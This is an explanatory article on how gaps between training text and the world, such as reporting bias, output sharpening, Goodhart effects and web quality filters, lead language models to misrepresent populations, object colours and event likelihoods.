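# Gaps between training data and the world, and how language models misrepresent society

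## How training text can misrepresent the world

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Developers train it on a very large body of text, called the training corpus, which typically includes web pages, books, news stories and scientific papers. The trained model can answer questions, draft documents and write in the voice of an invented person, and some researchers now use models in place of human survey respondents.

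Text is an uneven record of the world. Some people write much more than others, and some facts are so ordinary that nobody writes them down. Companies that assemble corpora then keep some pages and drop others. A model trained on this text can therefore sound like an expert and still give wrong proportions of patients, workers, believers or voters. Detecting the error requires a ground truth, which here means the best independent measurement, such as a census or disease register.

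### Next-word training

Training works on tokens, fragments of text that are mostly words or parts of words. The program receives the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The procedure looks up the token that really does come next and adjusts the program's internal numbers so that this token would have had a slightly higher probability. It does this over and over, across the whole corpus. The quantity it drives down is the cross-entropy loss, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write as

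L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p

Here p is the distribution of text in the corpus, p̂ is the model's distribution, and E is an average over passages x. This stage produces a base model, which only predicts text. Later training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant.

The formula contains only p and p̂, so the world affects training only through the text. In an invented country, groups A and B have equal numbers of residents, but A is the group named in 75% of the corpus sentences that name a resident's group. A model that gives A a probability of q in such sentences has an average loss of −0.75 ln q − 0.25 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.75, where it is 0.562. A model that gave the true share of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.693, so further training would move it away from the true share and towards 0.75. Training would also lower q towards 0.75 in a model that started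 at 0.9, where the loss is 0.655.

Kalai and colleagues state that the optimal base model exactly matches the distribution of its training text (p̂ = p). They add that reaching this optimum would take a prohibitive amount of data, so real models only approximate it. The linguist Philip Resnik treats the same point as a matter of definition. In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024), he writes that a language model is good to the extent that it faithfully approximates a distribution over texts.

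It also matters who wrote the training text. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, argue that no model represents language in general. Every corpus samples some variety of language, which depends on who the writers were, in what setting they wrote and when. A model trained on that corpus represents that variety, even if nobody has identified it. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) describes a version of this problem that developers usually face. Text from the distribution they want is scarce, while generic web text, from a broader and different distribution, is abundant, so they train on the web text first and then adjust the model on the scarce text. But the distribution they want is still a distribution of text, which is different from a count of residents.

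### From the world to the output

People write about some facts about a population and not others, curators keep some of that text and discard the rest, and a model trained on what remains produces new text. Each of these steps can distort how the population is represented. The first can introduce reporting bias, a mismatch between how often something occurs and how often people write about it. In the second, distortion can come from quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that decide which web pages to keep.

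The effect of writing and keeping together fits in one formula. Let s be a group's share of the world and w its selection weight, meaning how often its members enter the corpus compared with members of other groups. Then

share in text = (s × w) / (sum of s × w over all groups)

Only the ratios between weights matter. In the invented country, each group has s = 0.5. If people write about a member of A three times as often as about a member of B, the weights are 3 and 1, and A's share of the text is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5), or 75 percent. Because the factors multiply, the weight of 3 could also come from people writing about a member of A twice as often and a filter keeping pages about A one and a half times as often as pages about B.

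In the last step, sharpening can distort the proportions further. Sharpening is a model's tendency to produce the most common option more often than its share in the training text. One simple way to describe it is to raise the model's probabilities to a power and rescale them to sum to one. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) studies this operation for whole passages. A power of two squares the odds, so group A's odds of 3 to 1 in the text become 9 to 1. Group A, which is half the population, then makes up 90 percent of the people the model writes about.

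Sharpening favours whatever is common in the text, which need not be whatever people write about too much. The two effects can therefore pull against each other, as they do when the group with a weight of 3 is small:

| Group's share of the world | Share in text (weight 3) | Share in output (odds squared) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 10% | 25% | 10% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.1% |

In the middle row, the errors happen to cancel and the output is exactly right. In the bottom row, writers give a minority three times its due attention, but the group is almost absent from the output. A correct figure in a model's output is therefore weak evidence that the corpus was representative. Writers may also mention a group often even though the output under-represents it.

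In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) tested how strong sharpening is in practice, using three families of base models whose training corpora are public. They gave each model the first three to five tokens of a passage, had it continue for two to four tokens, and compared the variety of its continuations with the variety in the corpus. Their measure is roughly an effective number of distinguishable continuations. For OLMo, it was 338.6 in the training data, 297.3 when the model drew each token at random according to its own probabilities, and 218.9 when it always took the likeliest token. With random drawing, the shortfall was about 12 percent for OLMo and about 8 percent for the other two families, Pythia and GPT-Neo. This loss of variety is real but mild, so squaring the odds would overstate the sharpening in a base model. *On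 the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) discusses findings that the opposite can happen in long outputs, where the randomness per token grows because the model's small errors accumulate.

Post-training can distort a model's probabilities further. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, the base model's probabilities matched how often its answers were right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards the model for good answers. The people who rate answers may be part of the cause. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) finds that raters systematically favour familiar text, so a model that learns from their ratings drifts towards typical answers. A small experiment in *B-score* (2025) illustrates the result. Researchers asked GPT-4o for a random digit and raised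 the temperature, which flattens the probabilities before the program draws from them. At the highest temperature they tried, the answer was still 7 about 40 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a fair draw. OpenAI's corpus is not public, so it's impossible to tell how much of this preference was already in the training text.

### Why more text of the same kind does not help

Adding more text does not fix a lopsided corpus. Survey statisticians have encountered the same hope that a larger sample would correct a skewed one, and *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) presents an identity that shows why it doesn't.

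Take a population of N people, of whom n end up in a dataset by any route whatever, and let f = n/N. Let G be the quantity of interest, for instance 1 for a member of group A and 0 for anyone else. Let R be 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for the rest. The average of G in the dataset, minus its average in the population, equals the covariance of R and G divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting gives

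error = ρ × σ × √((1 − f)/f)

where ρ is the correlation between being in the dataset and the quantity measured, and σ is the standard deviation of that quantity. This is algebra, with no assumption about how the data came together.

Now suppose the dataset covers one percent of the population, so f = 0.01, and ρ is 0.005, a correlation most researchers would dismiss as negligible. For a yes-or-no question on which the population splits evenly, σ is 0.5 and the error is 0.005 × 0.5 × 9.95, or about 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of 400 people has a typical error of the same size. Meng's population was the 231 million or so eligible voters of the United States in 2016, so a dataset covering one percent of them would have 2.3 million records but be only about as accurate as that sample of 400. The correlation is realistic, since it is close to what Meng estimated, from a large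 election survey, for people's willingness to report a vote for Donald Trump.

Random sampling avoids the problem because it keeps ρ to about 1/√N, which is tiny for a large population. Meng compares it to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred well. Without random sampling, a larger dataset mainly narrows the margin of error around a wrong answer.

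During the pandemic, a survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week on vaccination in the United States, but by May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. Its effective sample size that April was below 10, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021), while a careful poll of 1,000 people came close to the official count. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports the same pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses erred by 37 percent on average and one with 2,700 erred by 14 percent.

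The same arithmetic applies to the invented country. Suppose its corpus mentions 1 percent of all residents. With weights of 3 and 1, that means 1.5 percent of A and 0.5 percent of B. Although ρ is only 0.05, the error is 25 percentage points and the effective sample size is 4. Collecting ten times as much text written with the same habits would bring in 15 percent of A and 5 percent of B, so A's share of the text would still be 75 percent. In Meng's identity, the last factor falls from 9.95 to 3, but ρ rises from 0.05 to 0.17 and the product stays the same. Text from sources with different weights would help.

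A corpus is only loosely analogous to a survey. A survey has a list of people, each of whom is in or out, whereas a corpus has documents, and one person may appear in ten thousand of them. It is also unclear what the full population of documents would be, so f has no definite value. As Meng says, the identity also requires that the recorded values are true. It covers who answers, and respondents who lie are a separate and harder problem. This matters for a corpus because text is full of fiction, jokes and mistakes. A language model also makes predictions conditional on a prompt rather than taking one average over its corpus, and a prompt that mentions a census may draw on quite different passages from one that asks for a short story.

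Two of Meng's warnings still carry over well. First, data quality depends on the purpose, so a corpus that is excellent for learning grammar may be useless for learning what share of nurses are men. Second, nobody can estimate ρ without a measurement from outside the dataset, because everyone in the dataset has R = 1. The same problem hinders survey statisticians' usual correction, which is to give under-represented people more weight. That correction works cleanly only when the chance of inclusion is known, and for web text it hardly ever is.

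### Goodhart's law

The gaps described so far can arise without anyone pursuing a goal. If writers write about one thing more than another, a corpus sampled at random from their writing will have the same imbalance. A different kind of gap arises when someone optimises a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they really want.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) attributes the best-known version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, to Strathern (1997). In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its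 proxy, and distinguish four kinds.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form and the only unavoidable one. A proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidates will usually not be the best. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the proxy to values where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was designed for, so a rule that predicts storm damage from its readings would fail in the strongest storms. Causal Goodhart comes from changing the proxy in a way that doesn't change the goal. A teacher who alters the marks in the register raises the average without improving what students have learned. Adversarial Goodhart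 involves other people who exploit the proxy for their own aims. In colonial Hanoi, the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, so the catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

The harm from optimizing a proxy depends on how the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that when very large discrepancies are common enough, continuing to optimize the proxy harms the goal. When large discrepancies are rarer, further optimization can simply fail to help.

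One can tell a Goodhart effect from plain sampling bias by checking whether the gap widens as the pressure increases. Next-word training on the invented corpus brings a model to 75 percent, and further training keeps it there. With a filter, the gap can widen. In a simple example, pages about A and B are equally good and their quality scores follow the same bell curve, but the scoring program then adds half a standard deviation to every page about A because of its style. With the cut-off at the average score of B's pages, 69 percent of A's pages and 50 percent of B's pass, a ratio of 1.4. If the cut-off is two standard deviations higher, 6.7 percent of A's pages and 2.3 percent of B's pass, a ratio of 2.9. The same bonus therefore produces a selection weight of nearly 3 when selection is stricter. Raters' approval in post-training is also a proxy, so if raters prefer the familiar, training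 harder on their approval should sharpen the output further.

### Two positions

People who accept all of this arithmetic still disagree about how much it matters for a capable model.

Resnik argues that language models reproduce the distortions in their training text by design, and illustrates this with three statements about nurses. A nurse is a healthcare worker by definition. A nurse is likely to wear blue at work, which happens to be true and is harmless to use. A nurse is also likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, which is statistically true at present, but it would be wrong to assume from this that a woman at a party is a nurse. All three appear in a corpus as the same kind of pattern, words occurring near other words, and pretraining cannot distinguish them. Resnik concludes that the problem is fundamental to how these models work and that fixes made after training can only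 partly solve it. Grieve and colleagues agree with much of this analysis but are more hopeful about a solution. They attribute many of the problems to a mismatch between the variety of language a model is supposed to represent and the variety its corpus does represent, and say developers could compile better corpora.

The prediction view starts from how hard it is to predict the next word. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) describes a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Anyone can write such a page by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a program predicting it from left to right has to factor the products. Much ordinary text is hard to predict in a similar way, since the results section of a paper depends on how an experiment came out, and a news story depends on what happened that day. Yudkowsky cites a remark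 by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that text is the shadow of the processes that caused it, and that learning to predict text means learning to predict those processes. Predicting a writer's mistakes also takes a model of the writer and of the facts the writer got wrong. A corpus also includes log files, research papers and official statistics that were meant to record the world accurately. A program that predicts the whole corpus well should have the true figures available somewhere.

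Several commenters objected that the essay proves something about the training task but little about the trained program, since a task may reward superhuman inference that a given system never achieves. Defenders replied that the argument was only about the direction in which training pushes models, and that this push doesn't stop at human ability. That seems right, but it leaves open how far real models have progressed in that direction.

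Even a model that predicts its training text perfectly can give two different answers about the same population. In the invented country, suppose the corpus includes the national census, which shows A and B at 50 percent each, and the model has captured every cause of the text, including the census result and the writers' habits. When asked for the census figure, it gives 50 percent. When asked for a story about a resident, it still makes the resident a member of A three times in four, because the stories in the corpus do so and predicting them correctly minimizes its loss. The pseudonymous writer Janus, whom a commenter quotes in the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, describes the objective as "Bayes-optimal conditional inference over the prior of the training distribution". The prior in this description is that of the corpus.

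A model's stated distribution is the set of percentages it gives when asked how common something is. Its generated distribution is the set of proportions found by having it produce many people or answers and counting them. In its strongest form, the prediction view implies that the stated distribution will be good wherever official figures are in the corpus, but that the generated one will be good only if the prompt makes clear that the world's proportions are wanted. Resnik accepts that a model may describe a bias correctly, or answer without bias when asked directly, but denies that this is much evidence about the associations at work when nobody asks. The disagreement is therefore about whether a model that has learned the right figures also applies them in tasks that never mention them.

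Early evidence suggests that a language model that can describe a distribution can't necessarily sample from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports this failure in models post-trained to follow instructions and, based on a comparison with base models, attributes it to the post-training. If this is right, the training corpus is not the main cause of these failures, and they don't settle whether models inherit their picture of society from the corpus.

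## The colours of objects: facts people rarely write down

Most people agree that bananas are typically yellow, but books mention green bananas more often. The colours of ordinary objects are a simple test of whether a language model reproduces the imbalances in its training text, because nobody seriously disputes the facts and developers have no reason to steer the model's answers.

### What people leave out

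Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times, "hugged" 610,000 times and "blinked" 391,000 times. Writers used "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time" and mentioned somebody's eyes about 390 times as often as somebody's spleen.

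At the time, many researchers were building databases of general knowledge by extracting claims from text, assuming that frequent claims were more likely to be true. Douglas Lenat described how a skewed sample misled Cyc, a hand-built database whose development he led. Cyc once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone in its records from that period was.

For traffic accidents, Gordon and Van Durme could compare the text with official statistics. The last column below shows their count of mentions divided by their count of crashes in the United States in 2006.

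| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

The ratios are rough because web pages discuss crashes from every year and country, but a plane crash seems to have thousands of times the selection weight of a motorcycle crash.

Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for this pattern. First, the philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers supply only as much information as the listener needs, so people rarely mention that a man has two legs or that a pencil is yellow. Second, people write about what they expect to interest others. A scratch on someone's left bicep is unusual but too trivial to report, whereas common facts do appear when people care about them. "Brown hair" appears 595,000 times in the web text and "red hair" 383,000 times,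 although red hair is still mentioned far more often than its rarity would suggest. The same habits could lead medical writers to over-report distinctive patients.

### Human judgements, book counts and early models

In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) measured how much of this bias reaches language models. The title refers to a thought experiment about an octopus, an animal without colour vision, that learns language without seeing what people are talking about. They found "green banana" about 4.3 times as often as "yellow banana" in the Google Books corpus. If four in five of the bananas people come across are yellow, then for each banana people come across, writers name the colour about 17 times as often when it is green as when it is yellow.

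For the ground truth, the researchers showed crowdworkers the names of 521 common objects and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how often each object comes in each of the 11 basic English colours. Every batch of 25 objects included spinach, and the researchers rejected any batch in which the worker's ratings did not make spinach more than half green. They rescaled each set of ratings to sum to one and averaged them across workers. The method relies on people's impressions rather than counts of real objects, and it seems to give rare colours too much weight, since "lemon" came out as only 73 percent yellow.

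A clustering algorithm then sorted the objects by how concentrated their colours were, regardless of which colour was most common. It produced 198 single-colour objects, such as carrots, 208 multi-colour objects, such as apples, and 115 any-colour objects, such as shirts. Paik and colleagues expected writers to name an object's colour least often when readers already knew it, and the book counts matched this. A colour word came directly before 5.6 percent of mentions of single-colour objects, 9.7 percent of mentions of multi-colour objects and 20.3 percent of mentions of any-colour objects.

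To find the colours implied by the text, they divided the count for each pair, such as "green banana", by the total for that object with all 11 colours:

P(colour | object) = count(colour, object) / sum of count(c, object) over all 11 colours c

The researchers tested which colours a model associates with an object by giving it sentences such as "Most apples are …" and comparing the probabilities it assigned to the 11 colour words. They tried several wordings and kept the best result for each object, which favoured the models.

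The colour counted most often in the books was right for 43.9 percent of single-colour objects. The best versions of three language models from 2019 and 2020 did worse, with 42.9 percent for RoBERTa, 40.4 for GPT-2 and 34.3 for ALBERT. For the same objects, the models' colour rankings had an average correlation of 0.63 with the book counts and 0.40 with human judgements. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can learn.

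These results are good evidence that the models inherited the bias, but weaker evidence that they amplified it. On average, the text-only models' predictions for single-colour objects were about 5 percent further from human judgements than the book counts were. But the best RoBERTa model was closer to human judgements than the book counts were in all three groups. The models' agreement with people was also only slightly lower for single-colour objects (0.40) than for any-colour objects (0.43), and it varied far more from one object to the next.

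Training with images helped. Paik and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with their captions. Because CLIP cannot complete sentences, they trained a small network to predict an object's colours from each model's internal representation of the object's name, then tested it on other objects. With 311 training objects, the correlation between the network's predictions and human judgements was 0.64 for CLIP, 0.55 for RoBERTa and 0.54 for GPT-2.

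Some of the benefit of images may come from the captions. In *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) trained a text-only model on image captions alone. It matched human colour judgements better than BERT, a standard model trained on general text, though not as well as a model that had also seen the pictures. People describing a photograph mention things an encyclopedia writer would not. In Wikipedia, the most common colour for a penguin is blue, because there is a species called the blue penguin.

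### The dispute over scale

Researchers then disagreed about whether larger models would reproduce the bias, amplify it or overcome it. The early evidence was discouraging. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared models with estimates of how often about twenty things happen in an American lifetime. The estimates included 23,040 breaths a day and one murder in every 229 deaths. They had the models complete sentences such as "The person is …" and calculated each action's share of the total score.

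Being murdered made up 3.0 percent of the total in web text, 5.2 percent in BERT and 7.9 percent in RoBERTa. Breathing also rose, from 0.35 percent in the text to 2.0 percent in BERT and 0.8 percent in RoBERTa, but its true share is about 24 percent. Shwartz and Choi measured the overall error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 2.94 for the text, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2, so all three models were further from reality than the text.

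This test measures what a writer would put after "The person is", not how often something happens. Few people would write that a person is breathing, except in an emergency. The result concerns the models' generated distributions and doesn't show what figures they would state if asked.

Zhang and colleagues tested colour, shape, material and size, and concluded that larger models did no better than smaller ones. The comparison behind this conclusion is weak. After the researchers optimised the prompts, the smaller version of BERT named the right colour 47 percent of the time and the larger one 30 percent. But the larger model did better on material (53 percent against 45) and slightly better on shape. The larger model's colour score was exactly the same before and after the optimisation, so the procedure may have failed for that model.

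None of these models had more than about 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the colour test with much larger models. The new test used a single wording, "It is known that most bananas have the color …", and one version put five solved examples before it. The table shows results for single-colour objects. The figures for RoBERTa and GPT-2 come from the earlier procedure, which was more lenient and included no examples.

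| Source of the answer | Parameters | Right colour first |
|---|---|---|
| Google Books counts | – | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa | 335 million | 42.9% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 40.4% |
| GPT-3, smallest | about 350 million | 19.7% |
| GPT-3, largest | about 175 billion | 82.3% |
| PaLM, smallest | 8 billion | 53.0% |
| PaLM, middle | 62 billion | 73.2% |
| PaLM, largest | 540 billion | 80.8% |

Across all 521 objects, PaLM's correlation with human judgements rose from 0.53 to 0.66 as the model grew, while its correlation with the book counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60. So the largest models were no longer just repeating the colour word that most often appears next to an object's name. Many of the remaining errors were debatable. Liu and colleagues analysed ten and considered only one, a red picnic basket, a clear mistake.

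They are cautious about the explanation because Google Books is not the corpus that trained these models, and counts of neighbouring words miss longer passages that state an object's usual colour. The word "most" in the prompt could also matter. People write "green banana" but seldom write that most bananas are green, so a model that has learned how writers use "most" can give the right answer without correcting for reporting bias. RoBERTa had not learned this, and it ranked green first when given almost the same sentence. The solved examples also mattered, since the largest PaLM model scored only 53 percent without them. They may have helped by making it clear that the question was about the ordinary colour.

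Frequency still affects newer models. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) examines colour errors that language models make when explaining hidden representations, and relates them to imbalances in how often things appear in training text. In four models from the Llama and Qwen3 families, a one-standard-deviation increase in the frequency gap multiplied the odds of a colour bias by between 5.7 and 9.3. But the gap predicted individual cases poorly, scoring only about 0.6 at separating biased from unbiased cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

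### Likely, unlikely and impossible events

Reporting bias should make it harder for a language model to learn to tell likely events from unlikely ones than possible events from impossible ones. Hardly anyone writes that a laptop bought a teacher, because that never happens, but unlikely events do happen, and people write about them because they are unlikely. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested both distinctions with pairs of sentences that differ only in who does what to whom. A model passed if it gave the more plausible sentence a higher probability.

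Five models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, scored possible events such as "The teacher bought the laptop" higher than impossible ones such as "The laptop bought the teacher" in 93 to 98 percent of pairs. When both events were possible, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", they scored the likelier one higher in only 74 to 84 percent of pairs. Average human ratings were right for 100 percent of the first kind of pair and 95 percent of the second. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear. Reporting bias is a plausible cause, but people also rated the likely and unlikely events closer together than the possible and impossible ones, so the second kind of pair was harder to judge.

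Later work showed that even the success with impossible events was fragile. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested 35 base models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2. For example, they compared the probabilities the models assigned to a car being given a parking ticket "by the explorer", which is odd but possible, and "by the brake", which is impossible but mentions part of a car. On pairs like this, no model did better than chance, and many did worse. Smaller models often beat larger ones. The probabilities seemed to depend heavily on which words usually occur together.

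A sentence's probability may be a poor measure of this knowledge because it also reflects how common the words are and how well they fit the topic. *Shades of Zero* (2025) reports that people rate impossible and inconceivable events as about equally unlikely, close to zero, yet can still tell them apart. A single probability would therefore not capture this distinction even for people.

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied the models' internal activity instead. They used sets of sentences about, for instance, chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable). For each pair of categories, they took the difference in the model's internal activity between matching sentences and averaged it over many sentence pairs. This gave a direction in the model's internal space, and they classified new sentences by their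 position along it. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions did at least as well as sentence probabilities for every distinction tested. The advantage remained on sentences built to mislead, including the set from which Michaelov and colleagues drew their English examples. Lepori and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that shifting a model's internal activity along these directions changes what it writes. Models of this size seem to represent the difference between an odd event and an impossible one, even when their word probabilities obscure it.

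### Images and captions

People who caption pictures leave out the obvious too. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimate that only 0.1 percent of the roughly two billion captions in LAION really describe where one thing is in relation to another. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2 percent. People also rarely use captions to count objects, mention what is absent, or describe what happened before or after the moment shown.

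The researchers evaluated 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, which varied in model size and amount of training data. Greater scale did not improve spatial or temporal reasoning. It helped very slightly with negation and more with counting, which is the most common of the four in captions. Adding captions translated from other languages did not solve the problem either, which suggests that speakers of those languages omit the same things.

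This is consistent with the results for colour. Kamath and colleagues left colour out because it is easier to learn. Black looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse, so a model can combine what it has learned about black things and about horses. "Before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so a model needs many more examples to learn what "before" means in a picture. Scale therefore seems to help most when a model can work out the missing fact by combining common concepts.

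Commercial models did much better on some of these tests. GPT-4o scored 91.5 percent on spatial relations but only 22.2 percent on negation, where guessing would give 25 percent. OpenAI's o1 scored 64.7 percent on negation. Their developers do not publish the training data, so it is unclear whether the higher scores came from scale or from purpose-made examples. Both models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones.

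People write down the missing information more often when asked for it. Kamath and colleagues had annotators caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from a standard dataset, 2 captions mentioned something absent and 2 mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. The effect on a trained model was smaller. One model's counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent after further training on a dataset in which 39 percent of examples involved counting. The same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7 percent.

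Vision models can also learn typical colours without any text. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) gave five vision models greyscale pictures of 708 kinds of object. They trained a simple classifier to predict an object's usual colour from each model's internal representation, and tested it on kinds of object not used in its training. It was right 40 to 44 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for always guessing the most common colour. DINOv2, which learns from images alone, gave the best result, and its larger versions did better than its smaller ones.

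When a vision model is joined to a language model, its knowledge of typical colours can cause the opposite error. Chen and colleagues asked three such systems for the colour of an object in a greyscale picture. The right answer was always grey, but the systems gave it only 15 to 23 percent of the time. Some of the errors may come from how the systems tend to answer short questions. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), which uses pictures of recoloured objects, finds that the visible colour often overrides the typical one learned in training. A model's answer can therefore draw on both the picture and the object's usual colour.

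### Inferring what nobody wrote

Text contains indirect evidence of facts that nobody states. Gordon and Van Durme pointed out that a writer who says "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" reveals that dropped glasses often break. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs, and someone who remarks that a tree had no branches implies that trees usually have them. A reader who understands why people mention things can infer the usual case from the exception.

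Shwartz and Choi tried to use this in 2020. They asked models to choose the more likely cause or effect of an event, and added sentences in which an expected effect did not occur. This usually made the models' choices slightly worse. One model rated it plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, the cook's eyes did not water. It had linked onions with watering eyes but had not accounted for the word "not".

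The much larger models that Liu and colleagues tested were far better at identifying typical colours, but the results do not show how the models learned them. They may have inferred the colour of bananas from remarks about unripe ones, or learned it from the occasional passage that says bananas are yellow. Phrases such as "a banana-yellow car" would also help, because they use the fruit as a standard for the colour. A few good clues are enough in each case because ripe bananas are all roughly the same colour.

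Facts about populations are harder to recover this way. A model can be right about bananas by ranking yellow first, but to describe nurses accurately it needs the share who are men. The phrase "a male nurse" suggests that most nurses are women, but not whether 2 percent or 30 percent are men. The colour experiments mostly scored the top answer or the order of the colours, so a model could do well on them with badly wrong percentages.

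## Quality filters on web text

Reporting bias comes from what people choose to write, and developers can distort the data further when they choose which writing to keep. Most large training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contains a lot of boilerplate, spam and pornography, so developers throw most of it away. OpenAI discarded about 98.7 percent of the web text it filtered for GPT-3, as Gao notes in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021). With a filter this strict, even a mild preference for one kind of page can make that kind far more likely to be kept than others.

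### How a classifier chooses pages

Some filters are simple rules, such as dropping pages that repeat themselves or contain too few common English words. Blocklists drop any page that contains a banned word. Many developers also use a classifier, a small program that estimates how closely a page resembles text they already consider good. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual procedure:

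1. The developers choose a reference set of good text, such as Wikipedia articles and books.
2. They turn each document into a list of numbers, either by counting its words and phrases or by running it through a small language model.
3. They train the classifier on equal numbers of reference documents and random web pages, so that it learns to estimate the probability that a document came from the reference set.
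4. They score the web pages and keep the top slice, for instance the best-scoring tenth.

The classifier learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of text, including topic, length and tone, because this procedure does not define quality. Its scores therefore depend on who wrote the reference set.

OpenAI's reference text for GPT-3 included Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examines who produces such text. In OpenWebText, a public imitation of the Reddit-based collection, 1 percent of the domains supply 75 percent of the documents, and the largest contributors are British and American news outlets. In 2016, 71 percent of Reddit's users were men and 59 percent were aged 18 to 29. Of the ten people mentioned most in English Wikipedia, seven are US presidents and the only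 woman is Queen Victoria.

Some newer filters use a language model's ratings instead of a reference set. To make the corpus FineWeb-Edu, developers had Llama 3 rate pages for educational value and trained a classifier to predict its ratings. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), they started from FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens that had already passed several rule-based filters. Keeping pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, while a threshold of 2 would have left 5.4 trillion.

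### Banned words and dialects

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) is the clearest early audit of a blocklist. It examines C4, a corpus that Google researchers built from the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl. One of C4's filters deletes every page containing a word from a list originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting obscene terms. The list includes "sex", so the filter removes medical advice as well as pornography.

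Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without the blocklist and found that it had removed 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the words, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a banned word. The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The blocklist was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientations than mentions of any other identity group. The researchers read 50 removed pages that contained "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22 percent of the pages with "lesbian" and 36 percent of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

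They also estimated each page's dialect with a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and census data about the places the tweets came from.

| Closest dialect | Share of pages the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

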